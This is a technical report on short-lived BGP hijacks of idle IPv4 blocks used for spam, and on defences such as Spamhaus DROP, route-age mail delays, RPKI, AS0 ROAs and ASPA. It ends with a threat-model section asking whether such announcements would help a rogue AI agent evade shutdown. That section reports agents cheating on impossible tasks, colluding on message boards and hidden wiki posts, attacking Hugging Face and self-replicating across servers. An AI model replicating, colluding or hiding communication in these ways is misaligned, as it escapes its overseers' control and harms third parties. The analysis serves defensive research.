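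Blocking by address works fairly well when the addresses return. Snowflake is a censorship-circumvention system that relays traffic through volunteers' computers. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) tested how long a censor's list of those computers stays useful without updates. The list still covered about 80% of the active machines the next day and about 65% after a week. By contrast, a list of last week's hijacked /24s would cover almost none of this week's.

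The three /8s of 2004 and 2005 were different because their routes kept reappearing. A blocklist could have included them in advance, but it would also have blocked many unrelated organisations. To block only the spammer's part, a mail server would have had to check whether the /8 was the longest matching route for the sender's address, and a list of addresses can't encode that condition.

### Spamhaus DROP

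The best-known list of hijacked blocks is DROP ("Don't Route Or Peer"), which Spamhaus provides for free. It is a small subset of the Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL), which mail servers use to filter incoming connections. Networks use DROP in routers and firewalls to discard all traffic to and from a listed prefix, including web traffic.

According to Spamhaus' *Don't Route Or Peer Lists (DROP)*, the list contains address blocks that professional spam or cybercrime operations have leased or stolen and use for malicious activity such as controlling botnets. Because some are leased, an entry does not prove that the holder withheld consent. Investigators add a block only after gathering evidence that criminals, or hosting companies that protect them, control it.

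Until 2024, DROP was limited to blocks that came directly from an address registry. A second list, eDROP, held blocks that someone had passed on to a customer. As registries ran out of IPv4 addresses, more organisations began to sublease space from brokers, usually for a limited time. Spamhaus (2024) therefore merged the lists on 10 April and made criminal use of a block the test for listing, however the user had obtained it. Spamhaus's DROP terms of use still contain the older rule about direct allocations. The merger notice is the better guide to current practice, and an eDROP file from Spamhaus (2026), dated 18 November, contains no prefixes and refers users to DROP.

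DROP is designed to block criminals who keep the same address space for a while. Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* describes the list as changing "quite slowly" and recommends that most networks download it once a day. A short-lived hijack could begin and end between two downloads.

Oliver and colleagues found 712 prefixes that Spamhaus added to its blocklist between June 2019 and March 2022, or about two every three days, and only some of those were hijacks. The ten ASes of 2013 and 2014 together announced almost five hijacked blocks a day. The periods differ, and hijacks may have become rarer, but a list growing at the 2019–2022 rate could not have kept up with the earlier campaigns.

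Of the prefixes that Spamhaus had labelled as hijacked, 70.7% had left the routing table within 30 days of being listed, compared with 19% of all DROP prefixes. Oliver and colleagues thought the listing might have made the addresses less useful and led the hijackers or their upstream providers to withdraw the routes. They could not prove this, and a hijacker who planned to leave anyway would produce the same result. The other 29.3% were still being announced a month after listing, long enough for even a slow list to block their traffic. ("Hijacked" here also includes blocks that someone obtained from a registry by fraud, and Oliver and colleagues left out 45 prefixes from two large African cases of that kind.)

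A companion list, ASN-DROP, contains the numbers of ASes that criminals control or have hijacked. It is more useful against a spammer who discards address blocks but keeps the same AS number, as the customer of EDPnet did for months. But a listed number may belong to a victim, because some hijackers name the block holder's own AS as the origin.

### The holder inherits the listing

A listing that comes too late to stop the spammer can still affect the organisation that holds the block, because the entry applies to whoever uses the addresses next. Tarun Dua's company in India, for example, had not yet started using its block when another network announced it. If a blocklist had listed the addresses after the route disappeared, other servers would have refused the company's mail on its first day of sending.

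More than half of the 100 holders whose records Vervier and colleagues checked seemed to be still in business, and a DROP entry would block their web traffic along with their mail. Spamhaus tries to avoid such damage. Its policy rules out listing space that a legitimate network controls, and it re-evaluates the entries every day. But during a hijack, the legitimate holder doesn't appear to control the block when it is viewed from the rest of the internet.

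According to Oliver and colleagues, the holder of a prefix on DROP has to show that the problem is solved and won't return before Spamhaus will remove the underlying SBL record and, with it, the DROP entry. The holder of an idle block may find it difficult to prove this, because it has no logs of the hijack and probably didn't know about it. An innocent holder's denial also looks much like a spammer's.

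Removing a prefix from a Spamhaus list doesn't update the copies that other networks hold. Spamhaus warns in its terms of use that a network with an outdated copy will run into errors when a registry reassigns listed space. Registries had taken back 8.8% of the prefixes that Spamhaus removed from DROP in the period Oliver and colleagues studied, and about half of those came off the list within a week of being taken back. An administrator who blocked a prefix by hand after receiving spam from it may never look at the rule again.

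### Following a complaint

Abuse complaints also come too late, and it is hard to tell who should receive them. If a message arrives at 2 a.m. over a route that lasts 15 minutes, and the person who received it decides to complain at 9 a.m., the route has been gone for more than six hours.

1. The recipient finds the connecting address in the header line that their own mail server added, and looks it up in whois. The registry gives the name of the block's holder.
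2. The recipient writes to the holder. If the company has closed, the message may bounce or reach nobody. If it is still in business, its staff search their own logs and find no trace of the spam, because the traffic never crossed their network. They may reasonably conclude that someone forged the address.
3. The recipient tries to find out which network carries the address. The route disappeared almost seven hours ago, so the current routing table has no answer.
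4. A traceroute towards the address stops at a router that has no route for it. The last network to reply had nothing to do with the spam, but it may get the next complaint.

If a route appeared at 1 a.m. and lasted 20 hours, a recipient checking at 9 a.m. would have until 9 p.m. to find the origin AS and its upstream provider. Whois alone would be as misleading as in the first case.

Spamhaus also says that restoring a hijacked block through the registry requires finding its proper owner, often a dissolved company, and then satisfying the registry's requirements. The work is worth doing, but Spamhaus considers it too slow for "stopping today's spam".

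### What the archives keep

Route collectors keep their records after a route is withdrawn, so an investigator can use the time in the mail log to find the route that was up when a spam message arrived. Vervier and colleagues found most of the hijacks they reported in such archives. Ramachandran and Feamster understated what an investigator can do afterwards when they called these spammers essentially untraceable, because few operators monitored routes between networks in real time and searching old BGP messages was hard work.

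The archived path shows the origin AS and its neighbours, and the upstream provider is usually the most useful to contact. Parts of the path may be false, but a real provider that carried the route can check which customer announced it. The provider will need the prefix and the exact time, because its routers may no longer have any record of the announcement when the complaint arrives. If the complaint contains only the spam and its sender's address, the provider would have to search the archive itself.

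Complaints eventually led EDPnet, the upstream provider, to end its customer's contract. By then, the customer's hijacks had gone on for 16 months, averaging about 50 a month, according to Vervier and colleagues. It is unclear when the first complaint arrived, so the 16 months may reflect late reporting more than a slow response from EDPnet. The customer usually stopped announcing each block within a day but kept the same connection, so complaints about different blocks could together build a case against it.

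The Bulgarian tenant lost its provider to complaints after only two months, but it had kept the same prefixes the whole time, so recipients had far longer to trace each one. Two cases are too few to tell whether that explains the difference.

Spamhaus tries to get providers' attention in a similar way. It lists the whole hijacked block in the SBL and adds pointer records for the networks that carry the block's traffic, often for a single router's address. A provider may notice an entry for its own equipment even if it would never look up someone else's /24. Spamhaus also treats it as a warning sign when a provider ignores SBL listings and notifications for a long time, or claims to have removed a spammer who keeps reappearing.

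Recent studies of other kinds of notice give little reason to expect quick replies. *Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI* (2025) reports detecting 220 apparent hijacks and sending 194 emails to networks suspected of causing them and another 194 to the apparent victims. Ten replies confirmed the events, about one for every 39 emails. Some recipients may have fixed the problem without answering, and the confirmed causes included technical errors and changes of ownership. But all the victims had issued signed route authorisations, so somebody had been managing their address space. The holder of a block idle for years would probably be harder to reach.

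*Behind the Curtain* (2025) examined how shared hosting companies respond when researchers warn them about vulnerable customer websites. Many did not closely monitor abuse or make customers fix problems, partly because they had so many customers and believed their own infrastructure was safe. Upstream providers may respond differently, especially since a hijack is more urgent than a vulnerable website, but a provider that sees abuse as its customers' problem is unlikely to investigate a route that has already been withdrawn.

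## Choosing defences at the mail server and in routing

A defender has to judge the route to act sooner than blocklists and complaints allow. Any mail server operator can delay mail from a new route. Only the upstream provider and the networks beyond it can reject the route, and they often can't unless the holder of the address block has already signed the right record.

### Making mail from new routes wait

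SMTP lets a server refuse a message temporarily. An ordinary sending server then queues the message and retries, usually for several days. Many operators already refuse the first attempt from any unfamiliar sender, a practice called greylisting. Byington proposed doing the same for unfamiliar routes. His server would answer with code 452, a temporary failure, for as long as his program rated the sender's route as suspicious, which is the first three hours for a stable new route.

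Greylisting normally works because a lot of spam software never retries delivery. A hijacker who runs proper mail servers can retry, but only while the route is up. With a three-hour delay, a route that disappears sooner delivers no mail, and the wait starts again with the next block the hijacker takes. The operation that Madory followed in 2014 kept each address range for an hour or two, so this delay would have stopped any mail it sent. A spammer who keeps a route for 20 hours can still deliver mail during the last 17.

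Waiting also helps blocklists, which miss the start of a spam run. If an automatic list takes half an hour to add an address, a three-hour wait gives it more than enough time. But a sender with a whole /24 could leave some addresses unused until the wait was over, and a list of individual addresses would not yet include them.

Some legitimate mail arrives late as a result. Three of the roughly 30 suspicious connections in Byington's log came from ordinary mail services, all during the routing change of 1 July 2008. One carried the legitimate message from the Tucows forwarding service, which would have arrived that evening instead of that afternoon. Another carried a message from mail2web, and Byington's existing greylisting had already delayed it because the recipient had not recently heard from the sender.

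The benefit at Byington's servers would also have been small, because nearly all the other senders were already on a blocklist. The most likely exception was the machine in the Russian provider's new /20, but a three-hour wait would have ended about four hours before the Composite Blocking List detected it. He never tested the refusals, because his program only logged connections.

An operator could probably avoid delays like those of 1 July by dropping the test for neighbouring ASes that have never appeared side by side in a path. Both services looked suspicious only because they failed that test. It adds little against hijacks of idle blocks, because the combination of prefix and origin AS is already unfamiliar, even if the hijacker forges the holder's AS number. Under Byington's formula, a long-established route falls below the threshold after about 15 days of absence, and most hijacked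 blocks had been idle for much longer.

A longer wait would catch more hijacks, since most of the hijacks in 2013 and 2014 lasted less than a day. Raising the threshold from 2.9 to about 21 would keep a stable new route under suspicion for 24 hours. In ordinary hours, Byington's program rated between 20 and 41 of its 271,000 prefixes as suspicious. At the same rate of new routes, a one-day wait would affect a few hundred prefixes, or about 0.1% of the total. But a message held for a day may be useless, for example if it contains a login code.

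The method also needs a live BGP feed at the mail server, which many operators don't have. For those who do, it is one of the few defences that need no action from the holder of the hijacked block or any other network.

### Routers that prefer familiar routes

Pretty Good BGP, which Josh Karlin, Stephanie Forrest and Jennifer Rexford proposed in 2006, applies similar caution in routers. A router records which AS has recently originated each prefix. If a different AS announces the prefix, or somebody announces a smaller piece of it, the router keeps using the familiar route for a trial period, so a false announcement that disappears during that period does little harm.

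This protects addresses in use, but an idle block has no familiar route for the router to prefer. Byington noted that the system was designed mainly against attackers who want particular addresses, for instance to impersonate their owner, whereas a spammer only wants anonymity. The system would help if a spammer announced part of a block that its holder was already announcing.

A stricter router could reject every new route for three hours, including routes to unused address space, but this would also cut off every newly connected network during that time, along with its websites and phone calls. Delay does much less harm to email, which is a good reason to apply the wait at the mail server.

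### Checks at the upstream provider

The upstream provider can stop a false announcement before it reaches anyone else. If EDPnet had accepted only prefixes that its customer had proved it could legitimately use, the false announcements would have gone no further. These checks take staff time and slow sales, and they mostly benefit people outside the provider's network.

Proof that a customer may use a prefix can be faked. Many providers build their filters from public routing registries, but Oliver and colleagues found attackers creating fraudulent registry entries shortly before using a prefix. Letters of authorisation, which St Sauver described in 2006 as a sign of a careful provider, are easy to forge. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026), an article from the Asia-Pacific address registry, advises providers to reject them.

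The article describes three hijacks in July 2025, lasting about 20, 15 and 5 minutes, that affected address space of LACNIC, the Latin American registry. The first sign was that a user's emails left the server but never arrived. Somebody had used forged documents and a lookalike domain name to impersonate a small Indonesian internet provider, and had persuaded a multinational carrier to connect the provider's AS number. The impostor then announced routes with several false origins behind that number. The carrier ended the connection after the registries and the real provider confirmed the fraud.

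The article does not report any spam from these routes, and interprets the attack as a test of how far such routes would spread. According to one passage, the announcements reached only a small part of the internet, but according to another, they propagated widely. The case still shows that someone was using announcements that lasted only a few minutes as recently as 2025, and that the weak point was the carrier's check on its customer's identity.

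APNIC recommends that providers check the registries' records and the age of a new customer's domain, and call the registered contacts. A call would probably have exposed this impostor, because the real company knew nothing about the request. A call is less useful for an abandoned block, where nobody may answer and the provider would then have to treat silence as a refusal.

Bogon filters don't block registered but unannounced space, the kind the hijackers of 2013 and 2014 took. Vervier and colleagues thought the hijackers preferred registered blocks because so many networks filter bogons automatically. If so, the filters changed which blocks the spammers took. There is no evidence that the filters reduced the number of hijacks.

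### Why Argus reported none of the hijacks

Argus is one of many systems researchers have built to detect hijacks from routing data. Vervier and colleagues checked their cases against it, partly because it kept a public history of its alerts. When the route to a network changed, Argus combined BGP data with pings to test whether the network's reachability had also changed. Its designers meant it to catch both false origins and forged paths, but it had reported none of the 2,655 hijacks.

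Argus and similar detectors build a model of how networks normally connect, then compare each routing change with it. Argus accepted the hijacked routes as legitimate because its model contained nothing about blocks that had no route before the hijack. Pretty Good BGP is limited for the same reason.

Byington's program instead treated anything unfamiliar as suspicious. It can therefore flag announcements of idle blocks, but nearly all its alarms were false. Vervier and colleagues suggested a narrower rule that looks for features shared by the hijacks they found. Only a handful of suspicious ASes had announced or carried all the hijacked blocks, so a newly announced idle block behind one of those ASes deserves more attention than new routes in general.

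The holder of an idle block can avoid most of this difficulty. Because the block should have no route, the holder can set an alert for any announcement of it. The alert may arrive too late to stop a 15-minute hijack, but it gives the holder the announcement's time and path, which help in contacting the upstream provider and contesting a blocklist entry. The alert works only if a monitor sees the route. *Global BGP Attacks that Evade Route Monitoring* (Birge-Lee, Apostolaki and Rexford, 2024) showed that public monitors do not record every route, even some that affect traffic widely.

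### How networks check a route's origin

A Route Origin Authorization (ROA) gives network operators a signed statement from the address holder, so they don't have to guess what is normal. ROAs are part of the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), in which the address registries issue certificates showing who holds which addresses.

1. The holder signs a ROA, which contains a prefix, the AS that may originate it and, optionally, the longest prefix length that the AS may announce.
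2. Other networks run software that downloads all the ROAs and verifies their signatures. It reduces them to a list of entries, each with a prefix, an AS number and a maximum length.
3. Routers fetch this list, by default every ten minutes, and compare each announcement with it.
4. If no entry covers the announced prefix, the result is "not found". If an entry covers it and both the origin AS and the length match, the route is valid. If entries cover it but none matches, the route is invalid.
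5. A network that enforces validation drops invalid routes. It accepts valid and not-found routes.

Suppose that the holder of 198.51.100.0/25 signs a ROA for AS 64500 with a maximum length of 25.

| Announcement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 198.51.100.0/25 from AS 64500 | Valid | Origin and length match |
| 198.51.100.0/25 from AS 64501 | Invalid | Wrong origin |
| 198.51.100.0/26 from AS 64500 | Invalid | More specific than the ROA allows |
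| 203.0.113.0/24 from AS 64501 | Not found | No ROA for these addresses |
| 198.51.100.0/24 from AS 64501 | Not found | The ROA covers only half of the prefix |

The last row is relevant to the /8 routes of 2004 and 2005. ROAs for smaller blocks inside a /8 do not make a route for the whole /8 invalid, so filtering by providers remains the main defence against such routes.

Networks could close the gap for idle space by also refusing not-found routes, but operators disagree about whether they ever should. James Bensley told NANOG (2026) that this was years away, because more than 95% of prefixes would need a ROA first. The internet engineer Job Snijders, commenting on APNIC's article, expected networks to accept such routes forever. He argued that if a registry's mistake made all the ROAs disappear, networks that refused not-found routes could no longer reach anybody. This objection would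 still apply if every prefix had a ROA.

### What ROAs would have done in 2013 and 2014

None of the blocks that Vervier and colleagues identified had a ROA when the hijackers took it. This was not surprising, because ROAs then covered only 4.1% of IPv4 address space. Still, if the hijacked blocks had been typical, about 109 of the 2,655 would have had one. Either ROAs were rarer among idle blocks or the hijackers avoided blocks that had them. (The comparison is rough, since the 4.1% is a share of addresses and not of blocks.)

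In about 92% of the hijacks, the origin AS was not the holder's. A ROA that authorised only the holder's AS would have made these routes invalid. In the other 8%, the hijacker put the holder's own AS at the end of the path, behind a false upstream. An ordinary ROA would not have helped, because origin validation checks only the origin AS, which was the authorised one.

A holder can deal with both kinds by signing a ROA for AS0. The number 0 is reserved and cannot appear in a legitimate path, so a ROA for AS0 means that nobody should route the block. Any announcement of all or part of the block is then invalid unless another ROA permits it, even if a hijacker forges the holder's AS number.

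AS0 ROAs suit idle space well, but somebody has to sign them. Vervier and colleagues thought this unlikely for orphan blocks, whose holders have disappeared. Many other holders were still in business and could have signed, if they remembered the block and thought the effort worthwhile. A holder also has to replace the AS0 ROA before using the block, or its own route will be invalid.

The registries could act for some missing holders. APNIC and LACNIC already publish AS0 ROAs for addresses they have not allocated, but separately from their ordinary ROAs, so networks must choose to use them. These records work like a signed bogon list and likewise omit blocks still registered to dissolved companies, because those blocks count as allocated. Vervier and colleagues called for a worldwide search for orphan blocks and for holders to return space they no longer need. Once a registry has reclaimed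 a block, it can sign an AS0 ROA for it. Spamhaus's experience with dissolved companies suggests the search would be slow.

A holder who signs a ROA in response to a hit-and-run announcement cannot expect it to work in time. Chung (2026), in *RoVista+*, found that a new ROA takes 60 to 120 minutes to take effect, and a 15-minute route would be gone by then. If a route lasted 20 hours and the holder signed an AS0 ROA as soon as it appeared, networks that enforce validation would drop the route for the last 18 or 19 hours, but in most cases nobody would notice the hijack that quickly.

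### Coverage and enforcement in 2026

ROAs have become much more common. By the end of 2025 they covered about 1.82 billion distinct IPv4 addresses, or 42% of the entire IPv4 address space, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). The share of routes covered is higher. *Routing security in APAC* (Hermoso, 2026) reported that 60.3% of IPv4 routes were valid in February 2026, while 37.7% had no ROA and 2.0% were invalid. *Routing Security Update* (Gorman, 2026) put IPv4 coverage at 61.7% on 1 April.

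ROA coverage of China's networks then rose from 4% in April to 81% in July, as Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* describes. By July, Hurricane Electric, a large carrier, counted ROAs for 65.58% of IPv4 prefixes worldwide, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past*. The Chinese registry's AS0 entries increased from 1 to 439 over the same months. They are a small share of its 95,535 entries, but the increase shows that a registry can produce AS0 records in bulk once it decides to.

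None of these figures shows how well idle space is protected. Route counts exclude it because an idle block has no route, and the address total combines idle space with space in use. Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond origin validation*, concluded that hijacking unannounced space remains entirely feasible where holders do not maintain their records. Coverage is probably lower for idle blocks than for blocks in use, because a holder that runs a network has a direct reason to protect its traffic.

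The remaining gaps may also be harder to close. *ru-RPKI-ready* (2025) judged that many announced prefixes without ROAs could easily get them, and the largest share of these belonged to Chinese and Korean networks, including China Mobile. China has since created ROAs for most of its routes. The difficult cases included prefixes held by major US federal institutions such as the Department of Defense.

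A ROA blocks announcements only if other networks enforce it, and enforcement is much less common than signing. A study of more than 28,000 ASes, cited by Servillo and colleagues, found that 36.2% did no origin validation and only 12.3% were fully protected. Chung measured 21,827 ASes and found 2,942 protected, or 13%. Only 1,127 of these filtered routes themselves, so most protected networks depended on an upstream provider's filtering. Hermoso reported a higher figure, with 26.6% of measurement points behind networks that validate.

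These counts understate the protection because a few large carriers connect many smaller networks. When one of those carriers drops an invalid route, hundreds of networks behind it may never receive the route. Kentik found that invalid routes rarely spread beyond a third of the internet. Spammers need a route back from every mail server they target, so this seriously limits their reach, but they can still send to mail servers in that third.

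Measurements of where packets go support this. *Beyond the Next Hop* (2026) ran repeated traceroutes to prefixes with invalid routes, and the share that headed for the invalid origin fell from 17.9% in the first seven rounds to 14.0% in the last seven. Routers had an alternative route for some of these prefixes, but idle blocks have none, so the percentages do not apply directly to hijacked idle space.

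Enforcement can block legitimate networks, which helps explain why operators postpone it. Most invalid IPv4 routes in 2026 had mismatched origin ASes, many probably because nobody had updated the records. CableLabs (2026) reported that 3.1% of invalid prefixes were unreachable from at least one network in its tests, and that these were most often leased. A company that rents addresses may therefore lose contact with part of the internet if the lessor has not changed the ROA. According to Hermoso, operators also worry about dropping customers' legitimate traffic. Address holders can also cut themselves off, as North Korea did when a mistake in setting up a ROA for its four /24s disconnected the whole country.

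### Forged origins, ASPA and BGPsec

Hijackers still forge the rightful holder's AS as the origin of their routes. In August 2026 somebody used a false route to intercept traffic for the software company Softaculous and deliver a malicious update to some of its customers. In *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, Madory (2026) found that the path ended in the AS of the rightful holder, the hosting company Hetzner. Hetzner's ROA allowed any prefix length from /16 to /24, so the false /24 counted as valid. The route appeared and disappeared repeatedly over two nights.

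Madory argued that a stricter ROA, limited to the /16 that Hetzner announced, would have greatly reduced the hijack's spread. That is sound advice for blocks in use, but it protects an idle block less, because a hijacker can announce the whole block at the length its ROA permits. An AS0 ROA avoids this problem because it authorises no network to announce the block.

Nearly all the monitors received the false route through a small hosting provider that did not normally carry Hetzner's traffic, which was the route's one other visible flaw. Madory thought an alert for unexpected upstreams could have caught it. Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) supports that kind of check with signed records. As APNIC (2026) explains, an AS holder publishes a list of its upstream providers, and other networks compare the paths they receive with it. For example, if AS 64500's record lists AS 64510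 as its only provider, a network that checks ASPA records can reject a path that shows AS 64511 passing on the route as AS 64500's provider.

An AS with no providers can publish a record that lists only AS0 as its provider. *ASPA RPKI BGP Path Verification* (Bruijnzeels, 2026) suggests such records for unused AS numbers. These records would have been useful against the hijackers of 2013 and 2014, who put the holder's AS behind a false upstream. The table applies each kind of record to the two groups of hijacks, assuming the network receiving the route enforces the record.

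| What the holder has signed | 2,454 hijacks with a false origin | 201 hijacks with the holder's AS behind a false upstream |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Accepted | Accepted |
| ROA for the holder's AS | Dropped | Accepted |
| ASPA record for the holder's AS | Accepted | Dropped |
| ROA and ASPA record | Dropped | Dropped |
| AS0 ROA for the block | Dropped | Dropped |

ASPA has the same practical weakness as AS0 ROAs, since both depend on the holder. The 201 hijacks used the AS numbers of 195 different origins, and each holder would have had to publish its own record. For a block that will stay idle, one AS0 ROA gives the same protection with less work.

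ASPA is also at an early stage. During 2025, the number of ASes with a record rose from 87 to 556, about 0.5% of those in global routing, and Servillo and colleagues counted 1,314 records in August 2026. APNIC's members have been able to publish records since July. *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects* (Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the procedure for checking paths, was still a draft in August. The working group had agreed on it but had not yet submitted it for publication as a standard.

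BGPsec would give stronger protection against forged paths. Each router signs an announcement before passing it on, and later routers check every signature, so a hijacker cannot insert an AS into the path without that AS's private key. In 2015 Vervier and colleagues considered it the only proper solution to forged paths, but it required new software and hardware in every router. Modern routers can handle the cryptography, according to Servillo and colleagues, yet almost nobody uses BGPsec. A single network on the path that doesn't support BGPsec removes the signatures, so early adopters gain very little.

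### Announcing unused space

Vervier and colleagues advised address holders to announce all their blocks, including unused ones. This gives detectors like Argus a normal route to compare with a false one. It also prevents a hijacker who announces a whole /8 from using those addresses, because routers prefer the holder's more specific route.

It works less well against a hijacker who announces the same block. The false route for the Indian network's /24 in 2014 still reached about a third of the networks that feed the RIPE collectors, which is about as far as invalid routes spread today. A holder that announces only a large block is also still exposed to a hijacker who announces a more specific route for part of it.

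Announcing a block also takes more resources than signing a record. The holder needs a router, a provider and somebody to watch the route, and the block starts to receive the unwanted scans that reach every announced address. Some organisations use their registered addresses only inside their own networks and may not want a public route to them. Announcing all the space that was idle in 2022 as separate /24s would add about 2.4 million routes, more than the IPv4 routing table contains today.

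For a block that will stay idle, an AS0 ROA is therefore usually the better choice. It needs no equipment, and its protection improves as more networks drop invalid routes. A holder that expects to use the block soon may prefer to announce it now with a strict ROA for its own AS, which makes announcements from any other AS invalid and gives monitors a legitimate route for comparison. Neither option is available for a block whose holder no longer exists. Until a registry reclaims it, protection depends on providers that check their customers' announcements and on mail servers that delay mail from newly announced routes.

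## Judging what brief network presence would offer an autonomous AI agent

Spammers can use short-lived announcements because they need to be online only while sending mail. An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and acts through software tools, for example by running commands. An agent running without its developer's permission might also need to be online only briefly, because it could do most of its work on its own machine and connect for a few minutes. Whether a short-lived announcement would help depends on what else the agent needs and whether an ordinary internet connection would work as well.

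### What a rogue agent has to secure

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents running on these models could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a further step, "rogue replication", in which agents copy themselves, secure computing power, evade shutdown and keep running after their assigned task has ended.

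*RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining the agent's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing itself on new machines, getting money or computing power, and keeping its access to those machines while staying out of human control. None of these involves announcing address space. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. All the models failed a simulated identity check and struggled to set up copies that would keep running.

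A year later, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, had a model carry out the whole sequence. They started it on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. It broke into a server in the United States, copied its weights and software there and launched the copy. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland then took over a fourth machine, in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers had rented all four machines and put an easy vulnerability in each target, so the result leaves open how the model would fare against defended servers. The experiment does show what kind of network access replication requires. The machines used their ordinary public addresses, and each finished copy ran the model on its own hardware.

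Having many copies also makes such a group hard to remove. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), researchers released an AI-driven worm into an isolated test network. Individual agents often failed to break into a machine, but other copies kept trying until an attack succeeded. The worm had no single point of failure, which made it resilient without needing to change or hide its addresses.

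### No documented case

Nobody appears to have documented an AI agent making a hit-and-run announcement. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 reports of incidents involving AI agents, first published between January 2025 and October 2026. They sorted the qualifying incidents into ten settings, such as coding, payments and cloud operations, none of which is internet routing.

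The lack of a known case involving an AI agent is only moderate evidence that none has occurred, because BGP records do not show whether a person or a program decided to make an announcement. For example, nobody has publicly identified the impostor behind the brief hijacks of July 2025. That operation did not require an AI, however, and there is no particular reason to suspect one.

The closest case to an AI agent misusing IP addresses seems to have been an accident. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, an Anthropic model taking a security test in January 2026 gave its target an IP address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable and kept the model from finishing the task. Nothing suggests that BGP was involved.

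### What an announcement supplies

A successful announcement gives the announcer a block of addresses that other networks can reach. If the block has been idle for years, it will usually have little reputation, good or bad, and whois will list somebody else as the holder. This helps anyone who expects to be blocked.

The announcement does not supply machines, electricity, storage, a physical connection or an upstream provider, so the spammers of early 2013 had to provide these themselves. Vervier and colleagues inferred that the spammers had set up dedicated machines, since a hijacked address is useless until somebody assigns it to a computer. A rogue agent would have the same needs, and would also require hardware powerful enough to run a large model.

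The need for a provider weakens the case for the technique more than anything else on that list. BGP runs over TCP, so a router must have a working link and an address on it before it can announce anything. An agent that can announce a prefix has therefore found a company willing to connect it. In most cases that company could also sell it an ordinary connection with ordinary addresses, which requires less trust.

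Finding such a provider may be less of an obstacle than it was. The impostor of July 2025 got a connection with forged documents, a task similar to the identity check that every model failed in RepliBench. But UK AISI expected later models to do much better because image generators had improved since its tests, so it would be unwise to rely on document checks to keep an agent out.

Withdrawing a route does not hide the machine from the provider, which knows which line the announcement came from. The machine stays in the same building, and somebody still pays for its power. Fresh addresses do not help if the provider disconnects the line or the data centre switches off the machine. Announcing a route does not protect the hardware or copies that a rogue agent would need to avoid shutdown.

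### Which tasks can be intermittent

An agent may need the network for very different lengths of time, depending on the task.

| Task | When it needs a connection | What a brief announcement would add |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Never, once the weights are on the machine | Nothing |
| Sending a batch of messages or web requests | Minutes or hours at a time | Fresh addresses that recipients have not yet blocked |
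| Leaving or collecting stored data | Minutes at a time | Little, because only the storage server needs a stable address |
| Copying itself to another machine | About an hour at a time | Little, because the other machine is the one that has to be reachable |
| Serving users | All the time | Very little, because users lose the service when the route disappears |
| Being found by other copies | Whenever another copy looks for it | Little, unless the copies know the next address in advance |

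The hour in the fourth row comes from the experiment by Air and colleagues, in which each step of the chain took 54 minutes on average, including the break-in. An agent could do a good deal with short periods online, since a machine that is disconnected most of the day could still carry out the first four tasks.

For three of those four, however, the agent only has to make a connection and receive the replies, so it does not need an address that strangers can reach. The exception is the batch of messages or requests, where the recipient may refuse the sender because of its address. Spammers face the same problem, and this is the only task in the table for which a short-lived announcement offers a clear advantage.

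The last two tasks need a long-lived route. A service that moves to a new address block every few hours has to tell its users where it has gone, and copies of an agent that have lost touch with each other have the same problem. The copies could agree on a list of future addresses, but the agent does not control those address blocks, so the list may be out of date by the time it is needed. A domain name could point to the current address, but the copies would then depend on a fixed name that a court can order a registry to take away.

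### Meeting over ordinary connections

A home computer can make outbound connections without anyone announcing a prefix for it, because replies come back over its provider's route, which has usually been up for months. An agent on a rented server or a hacked machine can also rely on the provider's existing route. If it wants to be online for only ten minutes a day, it can stop sending for the rest of the day without causing any routing changes outside its own network.

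Recent incidents show that agents can find a meeting place in this way. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in security tests, in environments it meant to keep isolated. Wang and colleagues recount that agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat through an internal software repository and noticed others doing the same. One of them opened a message board. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents met on existing infrastructure that they could already reach.

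Other agents communicated through public websites. In September, ITPro summarised a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had used ten more websites to leave each other messages. Most were wiki-style sites that anybody could edit, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site, and the agents also used a university's link shortener. In each case somebody else paid for a server at a stable address, and the agents only had to visit it. This arrangement suits copies of an agent that are online at different times.

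A meeting place does not always work. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the first step of the July incident with 70 agents, half of which could not finish their task because another agent had received their decryption key. A configuration file listed a shared message board. Eleven of the 35 agents without a key posted a request there, the first within 62 seconds of the start, but none received a key. Across all runs, none of the 233 agents holding a key opened the board. Agents can find each other only if they look in the same place, and a constantly changing address would make this harder.

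Ordinary connections leave traces too. Six independent investigators contributed to the Reuters findings, so messages on obscure wikis were evidently not well hidden. A server's owner has logs, and the agent's provider may too. These logs are much harder to get than the record of a BGP announcement, because an investigator has to know which server or provider to ask, and many of them delete their logs after a while.

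### Every announcement is public

An announcement works only if other networks receive it, so route collectors usually archive it too. Collectors may miss a route that reaches very few networks, but such a route also reaches fewer of the destinations the agent is trying to contact.

Each repeated announcement leaves more evidence in the routing archives. Vervier and colleagues started with 64 hijacked blocks and found about 40 times as many by looking for shared origin and upstream ASes. If an agent kept the same provider, anyone who recognised one of its announcements could find the earlier ones in the same way. Changing providers each time would break this link, but the agent would then have to pass a new customer check for every announcement.

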